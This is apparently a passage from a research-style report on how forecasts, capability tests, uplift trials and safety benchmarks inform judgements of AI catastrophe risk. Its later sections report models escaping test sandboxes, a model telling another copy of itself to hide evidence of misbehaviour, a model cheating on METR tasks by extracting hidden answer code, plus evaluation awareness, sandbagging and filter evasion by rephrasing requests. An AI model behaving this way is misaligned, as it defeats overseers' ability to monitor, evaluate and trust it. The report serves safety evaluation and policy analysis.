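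This is partly a matter of arithmetic. A consistent person's present estimate equals the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If her estimate is 0.1%, she can therefore see at most a one in ten chance of it ever reaching 1%. The median sceptic would have gone from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators had found the dangerous abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance. A sceptic can expect her estimate to change little and still be open-minded, provided she raises it if the unlikely finding occurs.

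The two groups also wanted different evidence. The sceptics would have learned most from a change of mind among superforecasters, and the concerned group from a change of mind among five named researchers who work on aligning AI with human aims. If at least three of those researchers halved their estimates of catastrophe, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. Some questions that feature heavily in public debate, such as whether American economic growth would average 4% a year or whether the US government would require testing before release, had no informational value for the median person in either group. A researcher who wants to persuade both groups may therefore need two studies.

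Resolving several cruxes might change beliefs more than resolving any one of them. The study does not show how much more, because participants did not say what they would believe if several of the events happened. Some events also make others more likely. For example, an AI system that can copy itself is more likely to exist in a world where AI already writes and deploys other AI, so learning one of these facts would change beliefs less if the other were already known.

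The groups agreed about more than their headline estimates suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low wellbeing. Much of their dispute was about timing. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450.

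The disagreement about dates reflected a deeper one about how to reason. Sceptics pointed out that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out this century, and that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants thought many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, because the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others. A test result alone cannot show which of these starting points is better.

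All of these figures depend on people knowing how they would react to events that have not happened, and there is reason to doubt that they do. In one hypothetical scenario, AI killed people in two separate incidents, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe to 37%. When the organisers asked again and allowed an hour, the median was 17%, lower than the group's initial median. Concerned participants also often said that new policies would hardly change their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates because of policy news during the study.

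### How much one question can reveal

In a second study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the institute looked for better questions by interviewing 21 specialists and three superforecasters one at a time. Interviewers asked each person for events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change that person's estimate of AI-related extinction by 2100. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their estimate of extinction would change if it happened.

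The researchers scored each question by its percentage of the maximum possible value of information. "Value of information" here means how much an answer reduces a person's uncertainty, whereas in decision theory it means how much an answer improves a choice. The calculation starts with a standard measure of uncertainty, which is highest at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%:

uncertainty at probability p = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

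value of a question = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer

percentage of maximum = 100 × value of the question ÷ uncertainty now

A question whose answer would remove all uncertainty about extinction would score 100%. The highest-scoring question in the study, at 6.34%, was about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response. The next highest, at 3.55%, was about whether AI systems would do something like freeze the assets, or block the votes, of a sizeable share of a country's people. For comparison, the researchers scored the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public forecasting platforms. The highest score among those was 0.28%, for a question about whether work on aligning superhuman AI would succeed.

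Even when a question has a single-digit score, its answer can nearly triple someone's estimate of the risk. For example, someone might put the risk of extinction at 1% and think a certain event is 20% likely. If she would go up to 1.4% when the event happens and down to 0.9% when it doesn't, the question of whether it will happen scores about 0.3%, like the best of the platform questions. If she would instead go up to 2.9% or down to 0.5%, the question scores about 6.3%. If she would take some precaution once the risk passed 2%, the question could change her decision only in the second case. The score does not include that threshold, so a low-scoring question can be more useful to a decision-maker than a high-scoring one.

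The low scores of popular questions are only a limited criticism of the platforms, because people often ask about events that interest them without considering what the answers might reveal about extinction. Still, nine of the 13 interview-based questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions with an answer by 2030, the interview-based ones were nine times as informative on average. If the two kinds were equally informative, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 40. Among questions with later answers, the interview-based ones were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

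The exact scores mean little because there were only eight forecasters. The 6.34% is an average, and it would be the same if one person scored the question at about 51% and the other seven scored it at zero. The 2023 exercise had a similar skew. Rosenberg and colleagues found the score of each concerned participant's most informative question, and those scores had a median of 5.3% but a mean of 11%. The conditional trees study also cannot show how a wider group would rank the questions. Its specialists were all very worried about AI and its superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so differences between them might reflect their training, their forecasting skill or their starting opinions.

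### Opinions since 2023

Since these studies, informed people have changed their minds about how important AI will be and how soon it will do certain things. There is much less evidence that they have changed their minds about the danger.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a large panel of AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found wide disagreement among the specialists, most of whose forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that 264 specialists and superforecasters gave in the summer of 2025 with their answers the following spring. Participants rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate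 Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The specialists' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. After the same nine months of news, about three-quarters of participants had moved by no more than one level, while 15% had moved up by more than that and 11% had moved down by more than that.

Even forecasters who had just updated their views may have changed them too little. The median specialist expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, succeeding 80% of the time. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a result of 3.1 hours.

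People who already expected rapid progress have also changed their forecasts. The AI Futures Project forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 over three months. The group's forecasts then moved only slightly earlier, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

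People can expect a capability sooner without raising their estimate of the danger. In 2023 both groups expected very powerful AI by 2100, but their estimates of the risk of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than a hundred. The sceptics' median estimate would have been 0.12% whether or not AI passed the study's test of coding ability by 2030. Faster progress should worry those sceptics who thought 2100 was too soon for AI to become dangerous, but someone who comes to expect better safeguards as well may keep the same estimate. Some concerned participants became more hopeful during the months when GPT-4 made it clear how fast AI was advancing.

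In the 2026 survey, 57.5% of specialists and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive. These answers don't show how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was, because someone could expect a positive effect overall and still see a 5% chance of catastrophe.

Surveys of this kind can also be hard to interpret. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would eventually describe AI progress up to 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. A forecast that 30% will choose "rapid" is different from a 30% chance of rapid progress, since a forecaster could be certain that the panel would split that way. Critics pointed out the confusion, and commenters on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked it for the correction. The institute's 2026 question about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI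 that outperforms most top professionals at non-physical work, also asked about the panel's future opinion. The median specialist gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The median specialist's midpoint estimate for when that would happen, if it does, was 2050.

A more informative approach would be to ask the 22 participants from 2023 for new estimates of the risk of catastrophe and compare the changes with those they predicted. Most of their cruxes will be resolved in 2030, but some partial evidence is already available. For example, the sandbox escapes by Anthropic's Mythos 5 bear on whether AI can evade control, but they happened in a deliberately weakened test environment, and the participants' question was about behaviour outside tests.

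### Whether the probabilities are good enough to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They hold that a government needs to justify costly restrictions in terms that reasonable sceptics can accept. There is no suitable record of past events for forecasting AI extinction, as there is for car accidents, and no theory that predicts what advanced AI will do in the way that physics predicts an asteroid's path. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor think deserves little authority here because forecasters disagree widely and nobody can check their skill at predicting events this rare.

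Forecasts of unlikely events are very hard to check. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 independent events whose true chance is one in 10,000. She has exaggerated every risk a hundredfold, but there is a 99% chance that none of the events will happen and her record will look excellent. Her success at predicting elections or wars a year ahead doesn't show whether she makes this mistake. On forecasting technological change over such long periods, Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that "there is no evidence that anyone can do this well."

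One encouraging result comes from Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered research on superforecasters, and his colleagues. They found that on some political questions, experts predicted 25 years ahead better than a simple extrapolation from past rates did. The experts were still much less accurate than when they predicted two years ahead or less, and the questions concerned slow changes of a familiar kind.

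Another reply is that decision-makers act on an implied probability even if they refuse to state one. In the release example, the chief executive should hold the model back if she thinks the chance of danger is above 15%, so if she releases it, she is acting as though the chance is no higher than that. If she states her estimate, other people can at least challenge it.

A rough range may also be enough when every estimate in it leads to the same choice. With her 15% threshold, she would hold back if she accepted the concerned group's median of 20%, and release if she accepted the sceptics' 0.12%. But if the possible loss were a thousand times greater, the threshold would fall to 0.015%, and she would hold back on either estimate. Several sceptics in the 2023 study reasoned similarly. One considered even a 1% chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity far too high, and saw no reason for policy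 to be different than if the chance were 25%.

Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of this move because large enough stakes can make almost any precaution look worthwhile. The study's figures support their caution. At least one sceptic finished at 0.0001%, well below even the lower threshold, and no available evidence can show that this person is wrong and the median sceptic right. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. Their argument is strong against a policy that depends on one particular probability of extinction, but weaker against using forecasts to find out which evidence would change people's minds, since the forecasts don't have to be accurate for that.

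In a related dispute in 2026, critics in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, questioned whether forecasting deserves its funding. The movement's donors support much of this research. One objection was that influencing a policy or someone's choice of career does not prove an organisation's worth, because the influence might have been harmful. The Forecasting Research Institute agreed that it should show more than influence, but said that confidentiality prevented it from publishing most of its evidence. It said it had informed AI companies' rules for developing more capable models and had advised senior American national-security officials. It also argued that donors should compare it with think tanks and organisations that publish data for everyone's use, whose benefits are similarly hard to trace.

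The institute's clearest public example concerns benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. Participants in its 2022 tournament had predicted that AI would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks, and progress on those benchmarks explained little of their disagreement about AI's effects. According to the institute, these findings helped persuade Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, to offer grants for better benchmarks. This is a traceable effect on a decision, but Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute's studies, and the example doesn't show that the new benchmarks led anyone to make a safer choice.

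The institute also conceded that typical specialists and superforecasters had often underestimated AI's progress, and said it was trying to identify individuals whose forecasts deserve more trust. It can do this for forecasts of AI capabilities, which can soon be checked against new models. But a forecaster's record on capabilities is not enough to establish whether they are also better at judging the risk of catastrophe.

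## What can be learned about a danger from AI before it causes a catastrophe?

Since no AI catastrophe has happened, researchers have no past cases to count. The clean record is only mildly reassuring because it is so short. People have had capable chatbots for about four years, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has used one to carry out a biological attack. If such attacks happened at random, averaging three every four years, a four-year period would still have a 5% chance of passing without one. The record therefore cannot rule out a rate of nearly one a year, although it fits a rate of one in a thousand years better. It also covers only past models, and the next one may be able to do things they could not. The lack of cases is one reason informed people still disagree about how worried to be, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*

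Researchers break the path to a catastrophe into steps and study the ones they can observe safely. A biological attack, for example, requires someone who wants to kill a great many people, materials, successful laboratory work, and the release of a pathogen that spreads faster than doctors can contain it. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism. The few who do rarely have the expertise to make a biological weapon, and the fear is that AI will supply it. With each research method, researchers can study only part of such a path and must make assumptions about the rest.

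| Method | What researchers observe | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Whether a model can answer questions or finish tasks that a dangerous project would involve | That someone could get the same help from it and act on it |
| Uplift trial | How much more people achieve with a model than without it | That the volunteers resemble real attackers, and that an attacker could complete the steps left out of the trial |
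| Attempt to elicit bad behaviour | What a model does when testers give it a reason and an opportunity to misbehave | That it would do the same outside the test, and that nobody would stop it |
| Incident record | Misuse or harm that has already happened | That someone noticed most of the cases, and that small incidents are a guide to large ones |
| Causal model | Nothing new, since it combines estimates for the separate steps | That it includes every important step and that the estimates are roughly right |
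| Trend extrapolation | How fast a measured ability has grown | That the growth will continue, and that this ability is the one that matters |

### From test questions to laboratory work

Capability evaluations are relatively quick, because testers can give the same questions to each new model. The well-known Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on parts of it, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. Novices who could consult models scored 28%. The novices may have used different models, but the gap suggests that users don't benefit from much of what a model can do.

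Low scores on tests like this used to be evidence that a model was unlikely to replace an expert, since it knew less than one. Companies can no longer make that argument because models now outscore the experts on most of these tests, as a researcher explains in a post for METR (2026). But a high score doesn't show that a model can replace an expert. Finding out whether a novice with a model could do the practical work required a study of novices in a laboratory.

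*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that did this in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet. For eight weeks the volunteers worked independently on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had goals but no instructions, and they had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus not known to cause disease. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced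 them.

Four people with AI models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). Most forecasters had expected AI to help much more. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports predictions from 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. Their median prediction was that 27% of people with AI and 12% of people without it would complete the sequence.

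The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 stages across the tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the stage. In an analysis added after the trial, they combined results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

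### What the trial leaves open

The main comparison included only nine successes in total, so little could be learned from it. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. At the much lower rate they observed without AI, they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core sequence. A finding of "no significant difference" was therefore only about one and a half times as likely if AI made no difference (roughly 95%) as if it doubled the odds (roughly 64%).

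The estimate of 1.42 is also inconclusive. Its interval includes both a success rate a quarter lower with AI and one more than two and a half times as high. For the core sequence alone, the same statistical model gives 1.32, even though the AI group completed that sequence slightly less often, because the model also uses results from the other tasks. That is a reasonable way to use scarce data, but it depends on AI having broadly similar effects on different kinds of laboratory work.

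The trial was also easier than a real attack in some respects and harder in others. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not require anyone to join the steps into a single project. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, work with other people, and practise using the models. The volunteers often didn't use the models fully, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to examine. Nobody yet knows which of these differences matters more. The trial also doesn't show how much AI would help trained biologists, who might get more out of a model because they can recognise a wrong answer.

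Its results may also go out of date quickly because of the way the models failed. They often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Researchers from the think tank RAND and SecureBio, which developed the virology test, later analysed the transcripts and found that incorrect advice was frequent, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Newer models can overcome this weakness, whereas they might have helped little if the main obstacle had been the volunteers' lack of manual skill. The volunteers began with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate for the best models. As of autumn 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with that year's models.

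### From laboratory skill to an outbreak

Even a precise measurement of uplift would leave open how many more people might die. A causal model connects the two by writing out the steps in between. A very simple one for novice attackers would be:

expected outbreaks = number of people who try × chance that each makes a dangerous pathogen × chance that a release causes an outbreak

The trial bears only on the second factor, and only indirectly. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the remaining judgements. The median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median rose to 0.7% when the forecasters were asked to suppose that, in a repeat of the trial, 25% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of the internet group.

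A fivefold increase in novices' success therefore corresponded to slightly more than a doubling of the overall risk. The numbers would fit if novices accounted for about a third of the original risk, since multiplying that third by five and leaving the rest unchanged gives 2.33 times the original total. Much of the remainder could come from laboratory accidents, which the survey's definition includes, and from attackers who already have the skills. This is only one possible explanation, because the median of many people's answers need not match any single model of the world.

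Someone who disagrees with the forecasters can use the formula to locate the disagreement. She may think far more people would attempt an attack once it became easier, which no laboratory trial could test. If so, she should expect the risk to rise by more than the trial's ratio, because the first factor, the number of people who try, would grow along with the second.

### Tests of behaviour and records of incidents

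To assess the risk of losing control of an AI system, researchers need to know what the system tends to do as well as what it can do. They try to provoke bad behaviour, as Anthropic did in its sandbox tests. An escape in such a test is good evidence that the model can escape and will do so under some conditions. The rate of escapes is much harder to interpret, because the testers chose conditions likely to cause trouble. The rate might be 39% in the tests and almost zero in ordinary use, where a model rarely has to escape to finish its work.

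Incident records come from the real world, so they avoid this problem. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that University of Cambridge research in July 2026 found Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other AI tools, not only for propaganda but also for combat operations and designing explosive devices. This is direct evidence that violent groups seek help from AI and can get at least some of it, which researchers running a laboratory trial have to assume. It does not establish that AI made the group more dangerous than a search engine would have, because that would require a comparison like the one in the biology trial. Incident records also leave out anything nobody noticed, and successful deception is especially likely to be missing.

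OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in the same month. This is better evidence about real consequences than a simulated escape, because the target was a real company. But researchers still have to judge whether the abilities and motives involved would carry over to a much larger incident, and a single case gives them little evidence for that.

A low number of recorded incidents can mean that a model behaves well or that its misbehaviour goes undetected. When METR (2026) examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI shared incidents from its own use of the model, including attempts by the model to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. These discoveries partly reassured METR, because they suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. METR also said it might become more concerned if future models showed much less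 misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it means that although frequent incidents are a bad sign about a model, a low count is not reassuring by itself, because the monitoring may be missing misbehaviour. Researchers would have to measure separately how much it misses. METR says that a traditional pre-release test cannot rule out that a model has merely become better at evading the monitors, because checking this requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

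### When the measurements break down

METR measures how long a task an AI model can handle by its 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Forecasters can extrapolate the trend in this figure, and the trend can also help in judging a single model. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessor, partly because this result was in line with the trend.

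METR's method for measuring time horizons stopped giving a usable answer with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one case, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
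| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

None of these methods is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure could understate its ability. Counting it as a success equates finding the answer key with solving the problem. Leaving the attempts out removes the data for several of the long tasks METR most needed, which is why the upper end of the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. If horizons double every four months, the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours equals about a year and a half of progress. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

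METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had provided and on the long-term trend in AI's abilities. The conclusion may well have been correct, but the trend is a weak basis for it, because one purpose of measuring a new model is to find out whether it has departed from the trend. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but also that the public should not rely on this evaluation as formal oversight.

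### Why a failure to find danger is weaker evidence

A tester who gets a model to do something dangerous has shown that the model can do it, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it can't. How much a failure should reassure her depends on how likely she was to succeed if the model could do it, just as the value of the chief executive's test depended on how many hazardous systems it caught.

A tester who finds no dangerous ability in a model may not have found the right way to ask. Drawing out a model's full ability, which testers call elicitation, is difficult even for simple tasks. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that questions chosen because they worked well on one model could leave another performing little better than chance. A company's testers may have only days or weeks before a release, while the public has months afterwards to discover better prompts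 and build tools that make the model more useful. A model could also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

Another difficulty is evaluation awareness, an AI system's recognition that someone is testing it. Li and colleagues measured this in 12 models. They collected 746 records of AI at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model to tell them apart. A model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen test record as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give a score of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their company's earlier ones.

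The real conversations behind these figures came from public collections, which may differ from the private traffic that companies see. The figures also measure only what models can recognise when asked, not how often they do so unprompted or whether they then act differently. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which strengthening or suppressing the signals inside a model associated with evaluation awareness changed its behaviour on safety tests. So awareness is at least sometimes a cause of good test results.

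A model might behave well because it recognises a test, or misbehave because it recognises that nobody in a simulation can get hurt. So when a model does something alarming in an artificial scenario, the result shows that it can do it, but leaves some doubt about whether it would with real people involved. Finding a dangerous capability is nearly always stronger evidence than failing to find one, but this advantage is smaller for tendencies.

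Test conditions can also differ from real use even when the model doesn't suspect it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues call the result an "evaluation gap". They warn that scores on standard tests "alone cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk", in a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*. In the biology trial, for example, models that had beaten most experts on tests gave novices little measurable help, so the tests had made AI look more dangerous than it turned out to be when those novices used it. Tests could also understate the danger if an ability appears only when a model has better tools or many copies work together.

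According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the same international report states that some models can distinguish tests from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly. Another obstacle is that developers often keep key information to themselves, according to the summary in CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. When a test score is reassuring, outsiders may be unable to check how hard the company tried to get a worrying result.

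### What decision-makers can still learn

Despite these limits, evidence about one step can sometimes show whether a danger is above or below a company's decision threshold. If testers try hard to get useful help from a model and fail, the later steps matter less. If they succeed, the company has reason to examine those steps more closely.

The biology trial did change some opinions. Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of their forecasters again after the results came out. Twenty-six lowered their estimates of a large outbreak, nine raised them and 30 left them unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so the trial may not fully explain this. The researcher writing for METR, who helped to run the trial, argues that it was also useful for measuring how well novices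 do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. If a later trial finds a large uplift, people will be able to compare its results with that baseline.

The trial cost $1.9 million. Suppose a repeat had a one in twenty chance of finding the fivefold effect that the forecasters considered. On their figures, that finding would mean an extra 0.4 percentage points of risk in 2028, or an expected loss of $4 billion if the outbreak did $1 trillion in damage. If the warning let governments remove 1% of that extra risk, the repeat would be worth about $2 million ($4 billion × 1% × 1/20) before counting the cost of the precautions, so at the same price it would roughly pay for itself. The one in twenty is invented, however, and the forecasters could be badly wrong about the risk.

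Speed is a more serious constraint than money. Four people spent more than a year on the trial, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. The researcher proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that companies apply to every model. If a trial showed that a certain test score corresponded to real uplift, companies could watch for that score. They would also have to develop safeguards before a trial showed an urgent need for them.

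This arrangement depends on a company being able to correct a mistake after release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the filters when a trial reveals a danger, and the researcher thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The company can't do the same for a model that people have already downloaded, so it needs the evidence before releasing one.

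## What can research show about whether a safeguard reduces the risk?

Research can often show that a safeguard works on a test, and sometimes that it works in use, but it can almost never show directly that the safeguard makes a catastrophe less likely. People easily confuse these claims, because a developer who announces a better test score may seem to have established all three.

The makers of a filter that blocks questions about growing dangerous viruses, for example, can test it on a list of dangerous questions and a list of harmless ones, counting how many it blocks from each. Much of the published evidence on safeguards covers only this kind of test.

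Research on whether the filter works in use has to cover what happens when people rephrase their questions, split them into innocent-looking parts and keep trying. If a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who makes 200 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Companies can pay people to attack a filter and search their records for real attempts, although the records leave out any evasion that nobody noticed. The evidence is weaker for safeguards that depend on a model's own good behaviour, because a model that detects a test may behave differently elsewhere.

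A filter's effect on the chance of a catastrophe depends on people and systems outside the test. Blocked users might give up or switch to another company's model. Other people might take more risks because they think the filter protects them. Nobody can count the attacks a filter prevented, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it.

Even the step from test to use is a large one. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, suggest a simple way to bring test results closer to real conditions:

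estimated frequency of harmful answers = (1 − share of requests refused) × how common such requests are in real use

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those for hateful or toxic content. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, requests for hateful or toxic content were nearly three times as common as those about self-harm. The formula gives about 11 harmful answers per million queries for self-harm and 69 for hateful or toxic content. Users would therefore receive harmful answers about six times as often in the second category, even though the refusal rates differ by less than three percentage points.

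This is still a count of answers, and some answers do far more harm than others. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those used levels with a principled basis. For catastrophic misuse, severity matters more than frequency, because one complete answer to a capable attacker could do more harm than a million rude answers.

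### Better scores and safer systems

A benchmark score is a proxy, something researchers measure because they can't measure what they care about directly. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) showed how misleading such proxies could be. They suspected that scores on many safety benchmarks rose simply because models were becoming more capable. If so, a company could train a bigger model, report its higher scores and claim progress on safety, a practice they called "safetywashing".

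To check this, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined each model's scores into one number:

capability score = w₁ × score on test 1 + w₂ × score on test 2 + … + w₁₂ × score on test 12

They put the tests on a common scale and chose the weights (w₁ to w₁₂) that spread the models out as much as possible. The resulting weighted score captured about 71% of the variation among the models. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, 0% that they were unrelated, and −100% that one was the reverse of the other.

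| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| It avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| It gives answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| It resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safeguards) written by people | HarmBench | −31.4% |
| It doesn't just tell users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
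| It lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to general capability. The highest correlations were about as high as the one between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests meant to measure much the same thing.

The improvement is still real when the correlation is high, because a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better in that respect, whatever the cause. But the company can't credit the improvement to its safety work, and the same growth in capability may have raised the risk of catastrophe by making the model more useful to someone building a weapon.

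The result also concerns comparisons between different models. When an engineer tests one model before and after adding a filter, most of the model's ability stays constant, so a better score is much stronger evidence that the filter had an effect. Ren and colleagues doubted that researchers would keep to before-and-after comparisons once a benchmark became popular, because earlier rules of this kind had lapsed.

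*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models choose dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 10% between general capability and safety. This fits the earlier finding that scores on tests of what models know often correlate with capability, while scores on some tests of what they tend to do don't. But a benchmark that is independent of capability may still fail to measure safety.

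Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether benchmarks with similar aims ranked the models similarly. Benchmarks meant to measure refusal of harmful requests often ranked them differently, as did those meant to detect unsafe content or measure bias. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, the way a test was scored predicted agreement better than the concept it was supposed to measure. For example, tests graded by another AI model tended to produce similar rankings. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement may not mean the tests are bad, because "refusal" may cover several tendencies. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of HarmBench, found evidence of this within a single benchmark, where several underlying traits predicted the models' responses far better than one did.

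A poor scoring rule can reward a model that can't tell safe from unsafe. R-Judge tests how well models judge whether records of AI agents at work are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, and 52.7% of its warnings are correct because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. It therefore scores 0.69 (2 × 1 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527). *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that five of 21 models scored lower than this program, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

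The same study compared 18 models on several tests of AI agents. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It was also the worst at recognising safe records in R-Judge, getting only 4% right. AgentHarm's main score doesn't separate refusal from failure, so a model that attempts a harmful task but lacks the skill to complete it can look as safe as one that refuses. Wang and colleagues don't regard disagreement between the tests as proof that any of them is invalid, because the tests measure different things. But a developer might choose a very different model depending on which score they use.

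Someone testing a safeguard can avoid the worst of these mistakes by keeping the model the same, using several kinds of test, and including harmless requests. Without the harmless requests, a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score. Desai and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

### What automated researchers can fix

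In August 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study that used most of these precautions and in which AI agents developed the safeguards. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small AI models, including deception, flattering users' mistaken beliefs, seeking power, and obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak.

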